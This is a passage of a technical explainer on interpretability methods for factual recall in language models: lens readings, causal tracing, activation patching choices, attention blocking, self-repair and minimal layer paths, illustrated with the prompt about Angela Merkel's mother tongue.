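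Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and places the Jacobian lens firmly in the first group. The lens shows what the model has represented but gives little information about how the model computed it. Suppose, in the same example, that "basketball" is readable at "Jordan" after layer 20. An MLP in layer 20 could have retrieved it, or an MLP in layer 6 could have retrieved it in a form that the lens cannot decode. If an earlier sentence mentioned basketball, attention could have copied the word from there without the model recalling anything.

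Nanda also considered a simpler explanation of the swap results. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction meaning "capital city". Swapping France for China would then change part of the answer directly, without a second lookup. Nanda thought this unlikely in the Claude models, because swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers worked much better than swapping the answer. But when Nanda and two colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the facts they tested were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. They reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and typos, but not those for poetry and arithmetic. The strongest evidence about two-step recall therefore still comes from Anthropic's models.

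A smaller replication, on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, produced worse results for the Jacobian lens. It compared how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would eventually predict. The Jacobian lens ranked that token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer the two were practically level, with a rank of 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens. Much of this is unsurprising, because the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues regard that as a point in its favor, since they designed it to show what a vector contains, not to predict the output.

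The Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens up to five places further ahead. This result is harder to dismiss, because the lens averages over later positions, which should help it with those tokens. Still, the larger of the two models has only 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The replication used 30 text sequences, then 150 with much the same result, and did not test intermediate concepts or swaps. The results give researchers a reason to check the Jacobian lens on their own model before relying on it, especially if the model is GPT-2 XL.

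The replication also showed that ranks can mislead. After most of the entries in $J_\ell$ were set to zero, the Jacobian lens appeared to outperform the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 test prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well by favoring them regardless of what the vector contains. "German" is a fairly common word, which is one more reason to check its rank in the Bill Gates prompt.

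### Do answers appear only at the end?

The largest recent study of facts under the logit lens concluded that models make their answers explicit remarkably late. Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, called this "late crystallization". The study took 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and looked for the earliest layer at which the first token of the correct answer $a$ entered the top ten:

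$$\ell^{*} = \min\{\ell : \mathrm{rank}(a, \ell) \le 10\}$$

If the token never entered the top ten at an intermediate layer, Gao assigned it to the final layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this happened for 702 questions, or 85.9 percent. The figure was 93.4 percent for Pythia-6.9B, 89.8 for Gemma-7B and about 71 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 27 for Mistral-7B. To check that the logit lens was not just failing to decode the vectors, Gao also trained a tuned lens for Qwen, which gave 85.7 percent.

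The rule for answers that never appear is a problem because it groups them with answers that appear only at the final layer, layer 28. If one correct answer jumps from 500th place to first at that layer and another is still in 30,000th place, both count as layer 28. Gao's table of results puts them in a single row labeled "final / never".

Many answers are probably absent. Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct answer over several false ones on only 181 of 817 questions (22 percent). Even if all 181 were among the 702 "late" cases, the model still got the other 521 wrong. A wrong choice does not prove that the model lacks the fact or that the first token of the correct answer missed the final top ten. But for at least 74 percent of the "late" cases, there is no evidence that the model recalled the fact.

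Gao's control experiment points to the same problem. To show that lateness was specific to facts, Gao applied the measure to sentiment classification, where the model decides whether a sentence is positive or negative. The late share dropped to 0.5 percent in Qwen and 2 percent in Mistral, as expected, but it was 100 percent in Pythia and Gemma. Gao explains that these two models cannot do the task without examples and leaves them out of the comparison. Excluding them is reasonable, but their scores show that the measure gives the highest possible score to a model that does not know the answer. Instruction tuning raised Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA and cut its late share from 85.9 to 37.3 percent, possibly because fewer answers were absent.

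An answer that the model never favors will be missing under both lenses, so their agreement does not settle the matter. The agreement is also weaker than the totals suggest. The logit lens and the tuned lens gave the same layer for only 74.9 percent of questions. Since answers that both lenses classed as late count as matches, this rate means that at least 90 of the 702 answers that were late under the logit lens must have appeared earlier under the tuned lens, and nearly as many must have been late only under the tuned lens. Gao's averages imply that answers visible before the final layer first appeared around layer 23 under the logit lens and around layer 8 under the tuned lens. Some of those early appearances may be common opening words, which the tuned lens can predict from its constant.

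Opening words are a wider problem here because many TruthfulQA answers are full sentences. A model asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds might correctly begin with "The", and the layer at which "The" becomes likely is almost no evidence of when the model recalled how digestion works. Gao checked 100 questions and found that later tokens appeared at similar layers, but that check used the same rule for answers that never appear.

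Even a real late rise in the correct answer's probability might not be specific to knowledge. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) applied the logit lens to TruthfulQA in ten models and found that the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer. That layer may be where a model starts to promote possible answers, true or false.

A better version of the study would include only questions where the correct token ranks first at the final layer, and would count late and absent answers separately. I would still expect many late answers, because the three-stage account predicts them regardless of where the model stores the fact. Gao's late figure for Llama-3.1-8B therefore need not conflict with patching experiments that place subject processing in that model's early layers.

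### What a lens reading can support

A lens reading supports a claim about readability at one position. For the Merkel prompt, a well-supported claim might be that, under the logit lens, "German" ranks first at "is" from layer 37 onward in most wordings of the question, and that "English" replaces it when the subject is Bill Gates. The claim should name the lens and the threshold, because changing either can change the layer reported. With Gao's measure, relaxing the threshold from the top ten to the top 100 lowered Qwen's late share from 85.9 to 64.7 percent.

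The lens can show a concept that the model isn't using for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and found "Spanish" among the top lens tokens whether they asked it to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or simply continue the text. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The model needed the concept for the first two tasks but apparently not for the third, and the lens readings alone didn't reveal this difference.

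Failing to find "German" is even weaker evidence. The model may have stored the answer in other coordinates, at another position or as part of a longer name, or it may not know the answer. The researcher can easily rule out the last possibility by checking the final prediction. To distinguish the others, the researcher has to intervene, for example by restoring the vector at "Merkel" in a run where her name has been corrupted and checking whether the model predicts "German" again.

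## Restoring and blocking activations to find the layers that matter

Restoring a single vector in a damaged run is the central step of causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues used to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The experimenter runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" as usual, and the experimenter saves every internal vector.
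2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "Angela" and "Merkel" before the first layer, so the model can no longer reliably tell who the subject is.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise but puts back one saved vector, at one position and one layer. The rest of the computation then continues without interference.

If "German" comes back, the restored vector carries something the answer depends on. Let $P$ be the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_*^{(i,\ell)}$ its probability when the experimenter restores the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The total effect is the damage the noise does, and the indirect effect is the part of that damage that one vector repairs:

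$$\mathrm{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \mathrm{IE}(i,\ell) = P_*^{(i,\ell)} - P_*$$

The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Run | Probability of "German" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | |
| Corrupted | 10% | Total effect: 50 points |
| "Merkel" restored after layer 15 | 35% | Indirect effect: 25 points |
| "of" restored after layer 15 | 10% | Indirect effect: 0 |
| "is" restored after the last layer | 60% | Indirect effect: 50 points |

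Restoring the vector at "Merkel" undoes half the damage. The last two rows would show the same pattern in any model. Because "of" comes before the name, the noise never reaches it, and its vector is identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring it changes nothing. The final vector at "is" determines the prediction by itself, so restoring it always brings back the clean answer. Indirect effects can't be added across layers. The vectors at "Merkel" after layers 15 and 16 hold much the same information, so restoring either one may recover the same 25 points.

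### The early site and the late site

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. They drew noise ten times for each prompt, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct token from 27.0 to about 8.5 percent, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring vectors had large effects in two regions. One was the final token in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the prediction comes from there. The other, which Meng and colleagues call the early site, was the last subject token in the middle layers. The average effect there peaked at layer 15 at 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect.

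They then restored the outputs of the MLPs and of attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the final token, where restoring its outputs in the ten layers around layer 32 raised the probability by about 8 points, to 16.5 percent.

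Individual facts vary a lot around these averages. When Meng and colleagues picked the best run of MLP layers separately for each fact, the probability rose to 23.6 percent on average, close to the clean value. The best single position and layer range for all the facts gave only 15.0 percent. Some of that difference comes from picking the highest of many noisy numbers, but it also suggests that the effect peaks in different places for different facts.

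The software library described in *pyvene* (2024) reproduces the result in about 20 lines of code. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern for 501 facts in GPT-J, though with more early attention at the last subject token.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the early site depends on the MLPs. They restored a vector at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers worked almost as well as before. This suggests that the low-layer vectors needed processing by later MLPs, and that the higher-layer vectors already contained the result. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such contrast. However, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) argues that this test does not suppress attention's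 influence enough, and reports that early attention contributes more than the MLPs at this token in Qwen-based models.

### How the experimental choices change the result

The size of the peak, and sometimes its position, depends on how the experimenter corrupts the subject. When Meng and colleagues used noise a third as strong, the total effect became too small to divide among the layers. The experimenter can instead use the matched Bill Gates prompt as the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two approaches in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. They restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak barely stood out when the subject was replaced. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

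One possible reason is that noise disrupts the model in ways that no real prompt would. Another is that the two corruptions remove different information. Noise hides nearly everything about Merkel, including that she is a person, while replacing her with Gates removes only what distinguishes her from him. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, similarly note that comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not reveal components that deal with political leaders in general. An experimenter can use this deliberately by keeping Merkel and changing "mother tongue" to another relation, which would show where the model processes the question instead of the name.

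Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the subject, rather than adding noise to it, whenever a suitable match exists. They do not claim that the results with noise are false. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a third option, overwriting the subject's embeddings with a constant vector found by training. In GPT-2 XL, this lowered the probability of the correct answer from 30.6 to 8.7 percent, compared with 12.3 percent for noise. It also singled out the important components more clearly. Restoring attention in layers 30 to 34 at the final token recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability, while most components recovered little or nothing. The constant was trained to make restoration work as well as possible, which partly explains the high recovery. But recovery was measured on facts not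 used for training, and most components still had almost no effect.

The way the experimenter scores the output also matters. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the correct token. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference $\Delta$, here between "German" and "English", scaled so that 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{restored}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

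Equal changes in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. Adding 2 to the logit for "German" raises its probability from 0.2 to 1.5 percent in one case and from 20 to 65 percent in another. Probability therefore exaggerates whichever component happens to act when the answer is already close to winning. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of MLPs at the last subject token and compared them with those at the middle subject tokens:

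| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject was corrupted with noise and effects were measured by logit difference, the middle subject tokens combined mattered more than the last subject token. The claim that the last subject token is special therefore depends partly on the metric.

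Probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. If corruption has reduced the answer's probability to 3 percent, a harmful component can lower it by at most 3 more percentage points. The logit difference has a different weakness, because it rises even if a patch only makes "English" less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this can happen when a patch damages the model indiscriminately, so an experimenter should also look at the two logits separately.

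The number of layers restored at once also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one at a time, added up the effects of neighboring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of restoring them together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15. The layers in a window may jointly do something that none of them can do alone, or restoring them all may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them.

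Restoring a window of layers also makes the location less precise. Meng and colleagues' MLP peak "at layer 17" covers layers 13 to 22, and the next window shares nine of those ten layers, so some of the curve's smoothness comes from the method. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first, but this can fail to find any location. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) patched single layers in LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B and found no range of layers that consistently recovered the correct answer. But those models were processing a wrong answer already added to the prompt, which is quite different from ordinary recall.

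### Combining and reversing patches

Since joint effects can exceed the sum of individual ones, an effect measured for one component may not hold once another has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a direct test for two components, A and B. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when the experimenter forces A to output $u$ and B to output $v$, with 0 standing for the normal output of each. Then calculate

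$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

$T$ is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing B's output normally lowers the logit difference from 5 to 3, but only from 4 to 3.5 once A has changed. Then $T = 3.5 - 4 - 3 + 5 = 1.5$, and the ordinary measurement overstates B's effect by a factor of four when A has changed. Patching A alone would not reveal this, because B would recalculate its output from the changed input.

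Kadu and colleagues ran the test in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the attention heads they studied, $T$ was typically only 2.62 percent of B's usual effect, although the largest value in a typical run was 17.4 percent. This supports treating those heads' effects as roughly additive. Early MLPs and late attention in factual recall would need a separate test.

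The direction of the patch matters too. Causal tracing repairs a damaged run, which tests whether a vector is *sufficient* to bring back the answer while the rest remains damaged. The experimenter could instead copy a vector from the Bill Gates run into the clean Merkel run, which tests whether the original vector was *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If the model needs two heads together, repairing only one doesn't restore the answer, but damaging either one breaks it. If either head is enough, repairing one restores the answer and damaging one has no effect. Some models have backup heads of this kind, so a layer that looks unimportant in one direction needs testing in the other.

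For the Merkel prompt, a sensible design would replace Merkel with Gates in one run and with a French speaker in another. It would score the logit difference, record each logit, and patch single layers in both directions before trying windows of layers. If a peak appears only when noise corruption, a probability metric and a ten-layer window are used together, the experimenter should report it as a result of that combination.

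### States the model never produces by itself

A patched run combines vectors that did not occur together in any normal run. After restoration, for example, the model may have a clean vector at "Merkel" and a noised one at "Angela", which no text would produce. Later layers might react to this combination in a way unrelated to normal recall.

Zhang and Nanda found some evidence of this when they added noise. Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small uses certain attention heads to copy the correct name, "Mary". In clean runs, these heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Replacing one name with the other kept the normal pattern but switched the names' roles. Restoring the heads that guide the copying recovered the whole logit difference in the replacement runs,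 but only about half of it in the noise runs.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a toy network to show how such a state can mislead. The network takes four numbers and has three hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5), \qquad h_3 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

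It classifies an input as A if the three add up to more than zero, and as B otherwise. To turn B inputs into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the average A input and the average B input, which is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$:

| Input | Vector | Hidden units | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | A |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
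| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| B, first case, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | A |
| B, second case, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |

Both patches produce the intended class, but the first works only through the third unit, which is inactive for every natural input. An experimenter who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that this patch had used the network's normal mechanism.

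Grant and colleagues tested three popular kinds of intervention and found that all of them moved activation vectors away from their natural distribution. This is often harmless, for example when the vector changes only in directions that later layers ignore, but it is hard to tell which cases are harmless.

One check is to measure how far a patched vector lies from natural ones. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a library for studying the models that score answers during training, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

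$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the vectors from clean runs and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, so a deviation adds more to the distance if it lies in a direction where clean vectors vary little. The library flags vectors with a large distance and treats those that also have large effects as more worrying. Estimating $\Sigma$ for GPT-2 XL would take well over 1,600 clean vectors or a statistical correction.

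In causal tracing, the experimenter has to apply this check downstream of the restored vector, which comes from a clean run and so will always look natural. Any unnatural states arise in later layers and at later positions, where the model combines the restored vector with corrupted ones. It would be better to check the vector at "is" a few layers later, or the attention patterns of the heads that read from "Merkel".

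Another check is to move the patched vector to the nearest mixture of natural vectors and see whether the effect remains. In the toy network, neither patched input counts as A after this move, even though the second had used a normal unit. Losing the effect is therefore a warning that the original result may be false, but doesn't prove it. Grant and colleagues also recommend repeating a patch in other contexts, because an unnatural state can leave the output unchanged in one context and alter it in another.

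Patching along a single trained direction can give misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions along which patching made a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching the entire MLP activation that contained the direction had no such effect. If a small part of a vector appears to control a fact, the experimenter should check that replacing the whole vector also changes the model's answer.

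### Blocking attention to the final token

Attention blocking prevents a token from attending to chosen positions, without adding noise or using vectors from another run. Geva and colleagues left the prompt intact and applied this method to the final token. They set each head's scores for the chosen positions to minus infinity before the head converted scores into weights. This made the weights for those positions exactly zero and increased the remaining weights, since the weights must sum to one. They did this for every head in nine neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

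In the Merkel prompt, they could cut the connections from "is" to "Angela" and "Merkel", or those from "is" to "The mother tongue of". Information from the name could still reach "is" through any layer left unblocked, which is one reason they blocked several layers at once.

Blocking the subject reduced the answer's probability by up to 60 percent in relative terms. A drop of that size would take an answer from 27 to about 11 percent, and the answer could still rank first, so the figure does not measure a loss of accuracy. Blocking the other earlier tokens, which express the relation, caused drops of 35 to 45 percent, in lower layers than for the subject.

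Some of the loss can come from blocking the *first* token of a prompt, which Geva and colleagues found usually lowers the probability substantially, whatever that token is. When they left it connected, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 percent, but the peaks stayed in the same layers. In the Merkel prompt, the first token is "The", which is part of the relation, so blocking the relation would exaggerate its importance rather than the subject's.

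They also checked which part of the name matters. Blocking every subject token except the last usually left the answer intact. When the block included the last subject token, the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent. This supports the special role of that token more strongly than causal tracing does, because blocking doesn't depend on noise.

### The evidence for the three stages

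The order of the two drops fits the three-stage account, in which information about the relation reaches the final token before attention extracts the answer from the subject. Blocking the relation in only one layer of GPT-2 XL made no noticeable difference, so this information probably moves to the final token over several layers.

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues decoded the vector at the last subject token with the logit lens and took the top 50 tokens. They then calculated the share of these that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. It was only about 4 percent when they decoded the average of the subject's token embeddings, so the layers must add most of the related words. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero lowered the share at layer 40 by about 88 percent,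 while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30 percent.

This is good evidence that early MLPs add related information, but it is less specific than it sounds. The list for each subject averaged over 1,100 tokens, so a match may be only loosely related to the subject. The measurement also relies on the logit lens, and setting an MLP's output to zero creates an unusual state that could disrupt the vector in general.

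The evidence for extraction is more direct. Attention at the final token wrote the eventual answer in 68.2 percent of prompts. This rate fell to 30.2 percent when Geva and colleagues blocked the subject tokens, and to 31.5 percent when they blocked the other tokens. It fell by up to half when they replaced the subject's enriched vectors with versions from early layers, which links extraction to the enrichment that precedes it. MLPs at the final token also wrote the answer, in 31.3 percent of prompts.

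These results agree with causal tracing that the last subject token matters and that attention delivers the answer in the upper layers. Blocking and restoring can fail for different reasons, which makes the agreement more convincing. But both studies used GPT-2 XL and selected correct completions from CounterFact in the same way, so they share the problem Saynova and colleagues identified, that many of those completions may come from guesses or heuristics.

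### Carrying a fact and storing it

None of these experiments identifies the weights that store a fact. This is clearest for a single-token subject, where restoring the clean embedding removes all the noise and recovers the entire total effect before any layer has run. The embedding identifies the subject, but the layers above may do all of the fact retrieval.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the opposite error is also possible. If an MLP in layer 5 adds "German" at "Merkel", that information stays in the residual stream, so restoring the vector after layer 15 could bring back the answer even if layers 6 to 15 did nothing. Likewise, the MLP outputs from layers 13 to 22 may depend on an earlier lookup.

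This also suggests another explanation for the peak Meng and colleagues found at layer 15. Restoring a vector too early leaves the model to finish processing a name whose other tokens are still corrupted, and restoring it too late has no effect because attention has already read from that position. Layer 15 may be the point in between where restoring the vector helps most.

An experimenter can test whether a vector carries more than the answer by moving it to a prompt that asks for a different fact. For example, the vector at "Merkel" in a prompt about her mother tongue can replace the vector at "Gates" in "The birthplace of Bill Gates is". If the model then answers "Hamburg", where Merkel was born, the vector carried enough to identify her or to supply several facts about her. To find out which weights supplied her mother tongue, the experimenter has to change the weights.

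## Testing whether the same fact can be recalled by other routes

Before changing any weights, an experimenter should find out whether the model has more than one way to get from "Angela Merkel" to "German". If it does, removing a layer that normally supplies the answer may have little effect, and the experimenter could wrongly rule that layer out.

### How models compensate for missing parts

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues encountered this problem in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which used 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

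For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, although it should usually be larger because later layers also lose the removed layer's output. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer in the middle of the model, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it by less. Together, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit at the middle layers. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 1.0 to the logit for "German" would lower that logit by only 0.3.

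Researchers call this self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found it when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the removal had taken away. They attributed perhaps 30 percent of it to the final normalization, which rescales the vector according to its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the rescaling amplifies what remains.

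Some of the rest comes from backup components. In GPT-2 small, three heads do most of the copying in the task about John and Mary. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the logit difference between the two names from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Removing a fully dormant backup from the intact model changes nothing, so Gong and colleagues first remove the main heads and then measure how much more each remaining head matters. Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best attribution method that used only the intact model.

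Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that later components switch on to take over when the main signal is removed. They gradually weakened that signal in four models that were judging statements true or false. Of the 81 later components they examined, 52 changed in proportion to the signal and in the opposite direction, with no threshold at which they took over. In this account, removing the signal merely releases an existing counterweight. If the same is true of factual recall, self-repair could hide a layer's importance even if the model has no second copy of the fact. They also tested the task about John and Mary in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could reach behaved as counterweights, but they did not test prompts that require the model to produce a fact.

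### Necessary and sufficient routes

A component is necessary if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the model succeeds with it while the alternatives are disabled. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied a case with two routes. The prompt "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should give "Real Madrid", and changing the year to 2020 should give "Juventus". In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, information about the year moved to the tokens of the player's name in the early and middle layers, and directly to the final token from the middle layers onward.

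Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year everywhere except along one route or both. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of an answer from another year. In three models, the increases in margin from each route alone added up to within 5 percent of the increase from both together. In the fourth, the sum was 7 percent below the increase from both. Of the prompts whose margin increased with at least one route, 73 to 82 percent showed an increase with each route on its own.

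When contributions add up like this, whether a route is necessary depends on how close the model is to giving a wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route through the name adds 3 to the margin and the direct route adds 2. The model prefers the correct answer when the margin is above zero:

| Open routes | Margin on an easy prompt | Margin on a hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | −4 |
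| Through the name | 2 | −1 |
| Direct | 1 | −2 |
| Both | 4 | 1 |

Each route contributes the same amount on both prompts, but either route alone is enough to produce the answer on the easy prompt, while the hard prompt requires both. An experimenter who recorded only whether the answer changed would therefore describe the same mechanism in two contradictory ways.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar dependence on the margin in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Changing 12 neurons could make a model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each riddle. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. This happened in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4,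 but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. (Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.)

### A minimal path for Angela Merkel

Hochman and colleagues applied the same distinction to the layers that process a subject's name. They looked for a minimal path, a set of layers that is enough for the model to produce the answer but no longer enough if any layer is removed.

They take the upper limit from the lock operation, so in the Merkel illustration the path must end by layer 9. A second operation, isolate, tests whether the model can skip some of the layers below that point. To test a path consisting of layers 4 and 8, the experimenter changes what each layer receives at "Angela" and "Merkel":

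1. Layer 4 receives the original embeddings of the name, bypassing the layers below it.
2. Layer 8 receives the output of layer 4.
3. The skipped layers receive vectors from the run on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is".

The third change is needed because attention at "is" can read from the name's position in any layer. With Gates's vectors in the skipped layers, anything attention reads from that position in those layers favors "English". If the model still outputs "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel's name or to pass on information about her.

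A greedy search builds the path from the bottom, always taking the longest jump that preserves "German" both when the higher layers run normally and when the name's vectors are locked after layer 9. The first jump goes from the embeddings to layer 4, because a jump to layer 5 produces "English". The second goes from layer 4 to layer 8. The search ends at layer 9, or earlier if locking the latest layer on the path is already enough.

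Hochman and colleagues look for an alternative path by repeating the search without the limit at layer 9. The jumps can then be longer, and the path can end anywhere in the model.

### Results for Llama and Qwen

Hochman and colleagues ran both searches on 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, all with single-token answers that the model gave correctly:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
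| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Mean layer at which subject processing suffices | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean length of the primary path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Mean length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

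The great majority of facts needed more than one layer, even on the primary path. The primary paths skip fewer layers than the Merkel illustration suggests. Counting from layer 0, Llama's average path spans about 5.6 layers and uses 4.9 of them, while Qwen's spans 9.0 and uses 7.0. Two-thirds of Llama's paths skip no layers.

An alternative path only has to differ from the primary one, so the two can share layers, but the alternative paths generally used deeper layers. Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of one path to the end of the other, which produced at least one further working path for 35.4 percent of prompts in Llama and 32.8 percent in Qwen.

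They then tested whether the vectors at the end of a path, called the finished vectors here, were enough to produce the answer. The table shows how often the model failed to give it:

| Vectors at the name's position | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal path, then Gates's vectors after its end | 99.50% | 94.95% | 99.40% | 94.35% |
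| Gates's vectors, then Merkel's finished vectors after the path's end | 44.50% | 76.60% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
| Merkel's finished vectors on the path and after it, Gates's in skipped layers | 34.45% | 48.25% | 53.20% | 64.55% |
| Merkel's finished vectors in every layer | 37.00% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

The first row shows that later layers almost always need to read the subject's information after the path ends. The second row shows that the finished vectors alone are often not enough. Locking a layer leaves everything below it intact, so attention may already have taken something useful from the earlier layers. "Processing is sufficient by layer 5" therefore means that it is sufficient given what has already happened in layers 0 to 5.

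Another test supports this explanation. In 50.1 percent of Llama's primary paths and 63.8 percent of Qwen's, at least one layer on the path had to pass information from the subject to later tokens. About 15 percent of all paths needed this as early as layer 0, which surprised Hochman and colleagues because the model should not have retrieved the answer by then. Attention may carry part of the name itself to "is", where later layers help look up the answer.

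### How far to trust the alternative paths

The search can miss paths because it follows only one sequence of longest jumps, and a shorter first jump might have led somewhere else. Hochman and colleagues therefore treat their count of alternative paths as a lower bound. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a related failure, in which a greedy search discards a component because restoring it has no effect unless a second component is restored too. Taking the longest jump each time also does not strictly guarantee that every layer in the finished path is necessary.

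The layer where a path ends is a less reliable measure than the path's length. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with Merkel's most recent vectors instead of Gates's, the average length of the alternative paths barely changed, but the average layer where they ended rose from 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suspect that the conflicting information about Gates had forced the answer to emerge earlier. The primary paths ended at almost the same layers as before, but the search had capped them there.

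The prompts cover many relations, but all the answers are single tokens. Hochman and colleagues also did not screen out answers that a model could guess from a name, so some of the very early end points may come from names that sound German or Japanese. The search counts a run as a success whenever the correct answer stays on top, so a fact with a large margin could withstand more skipping than one with a small margin.

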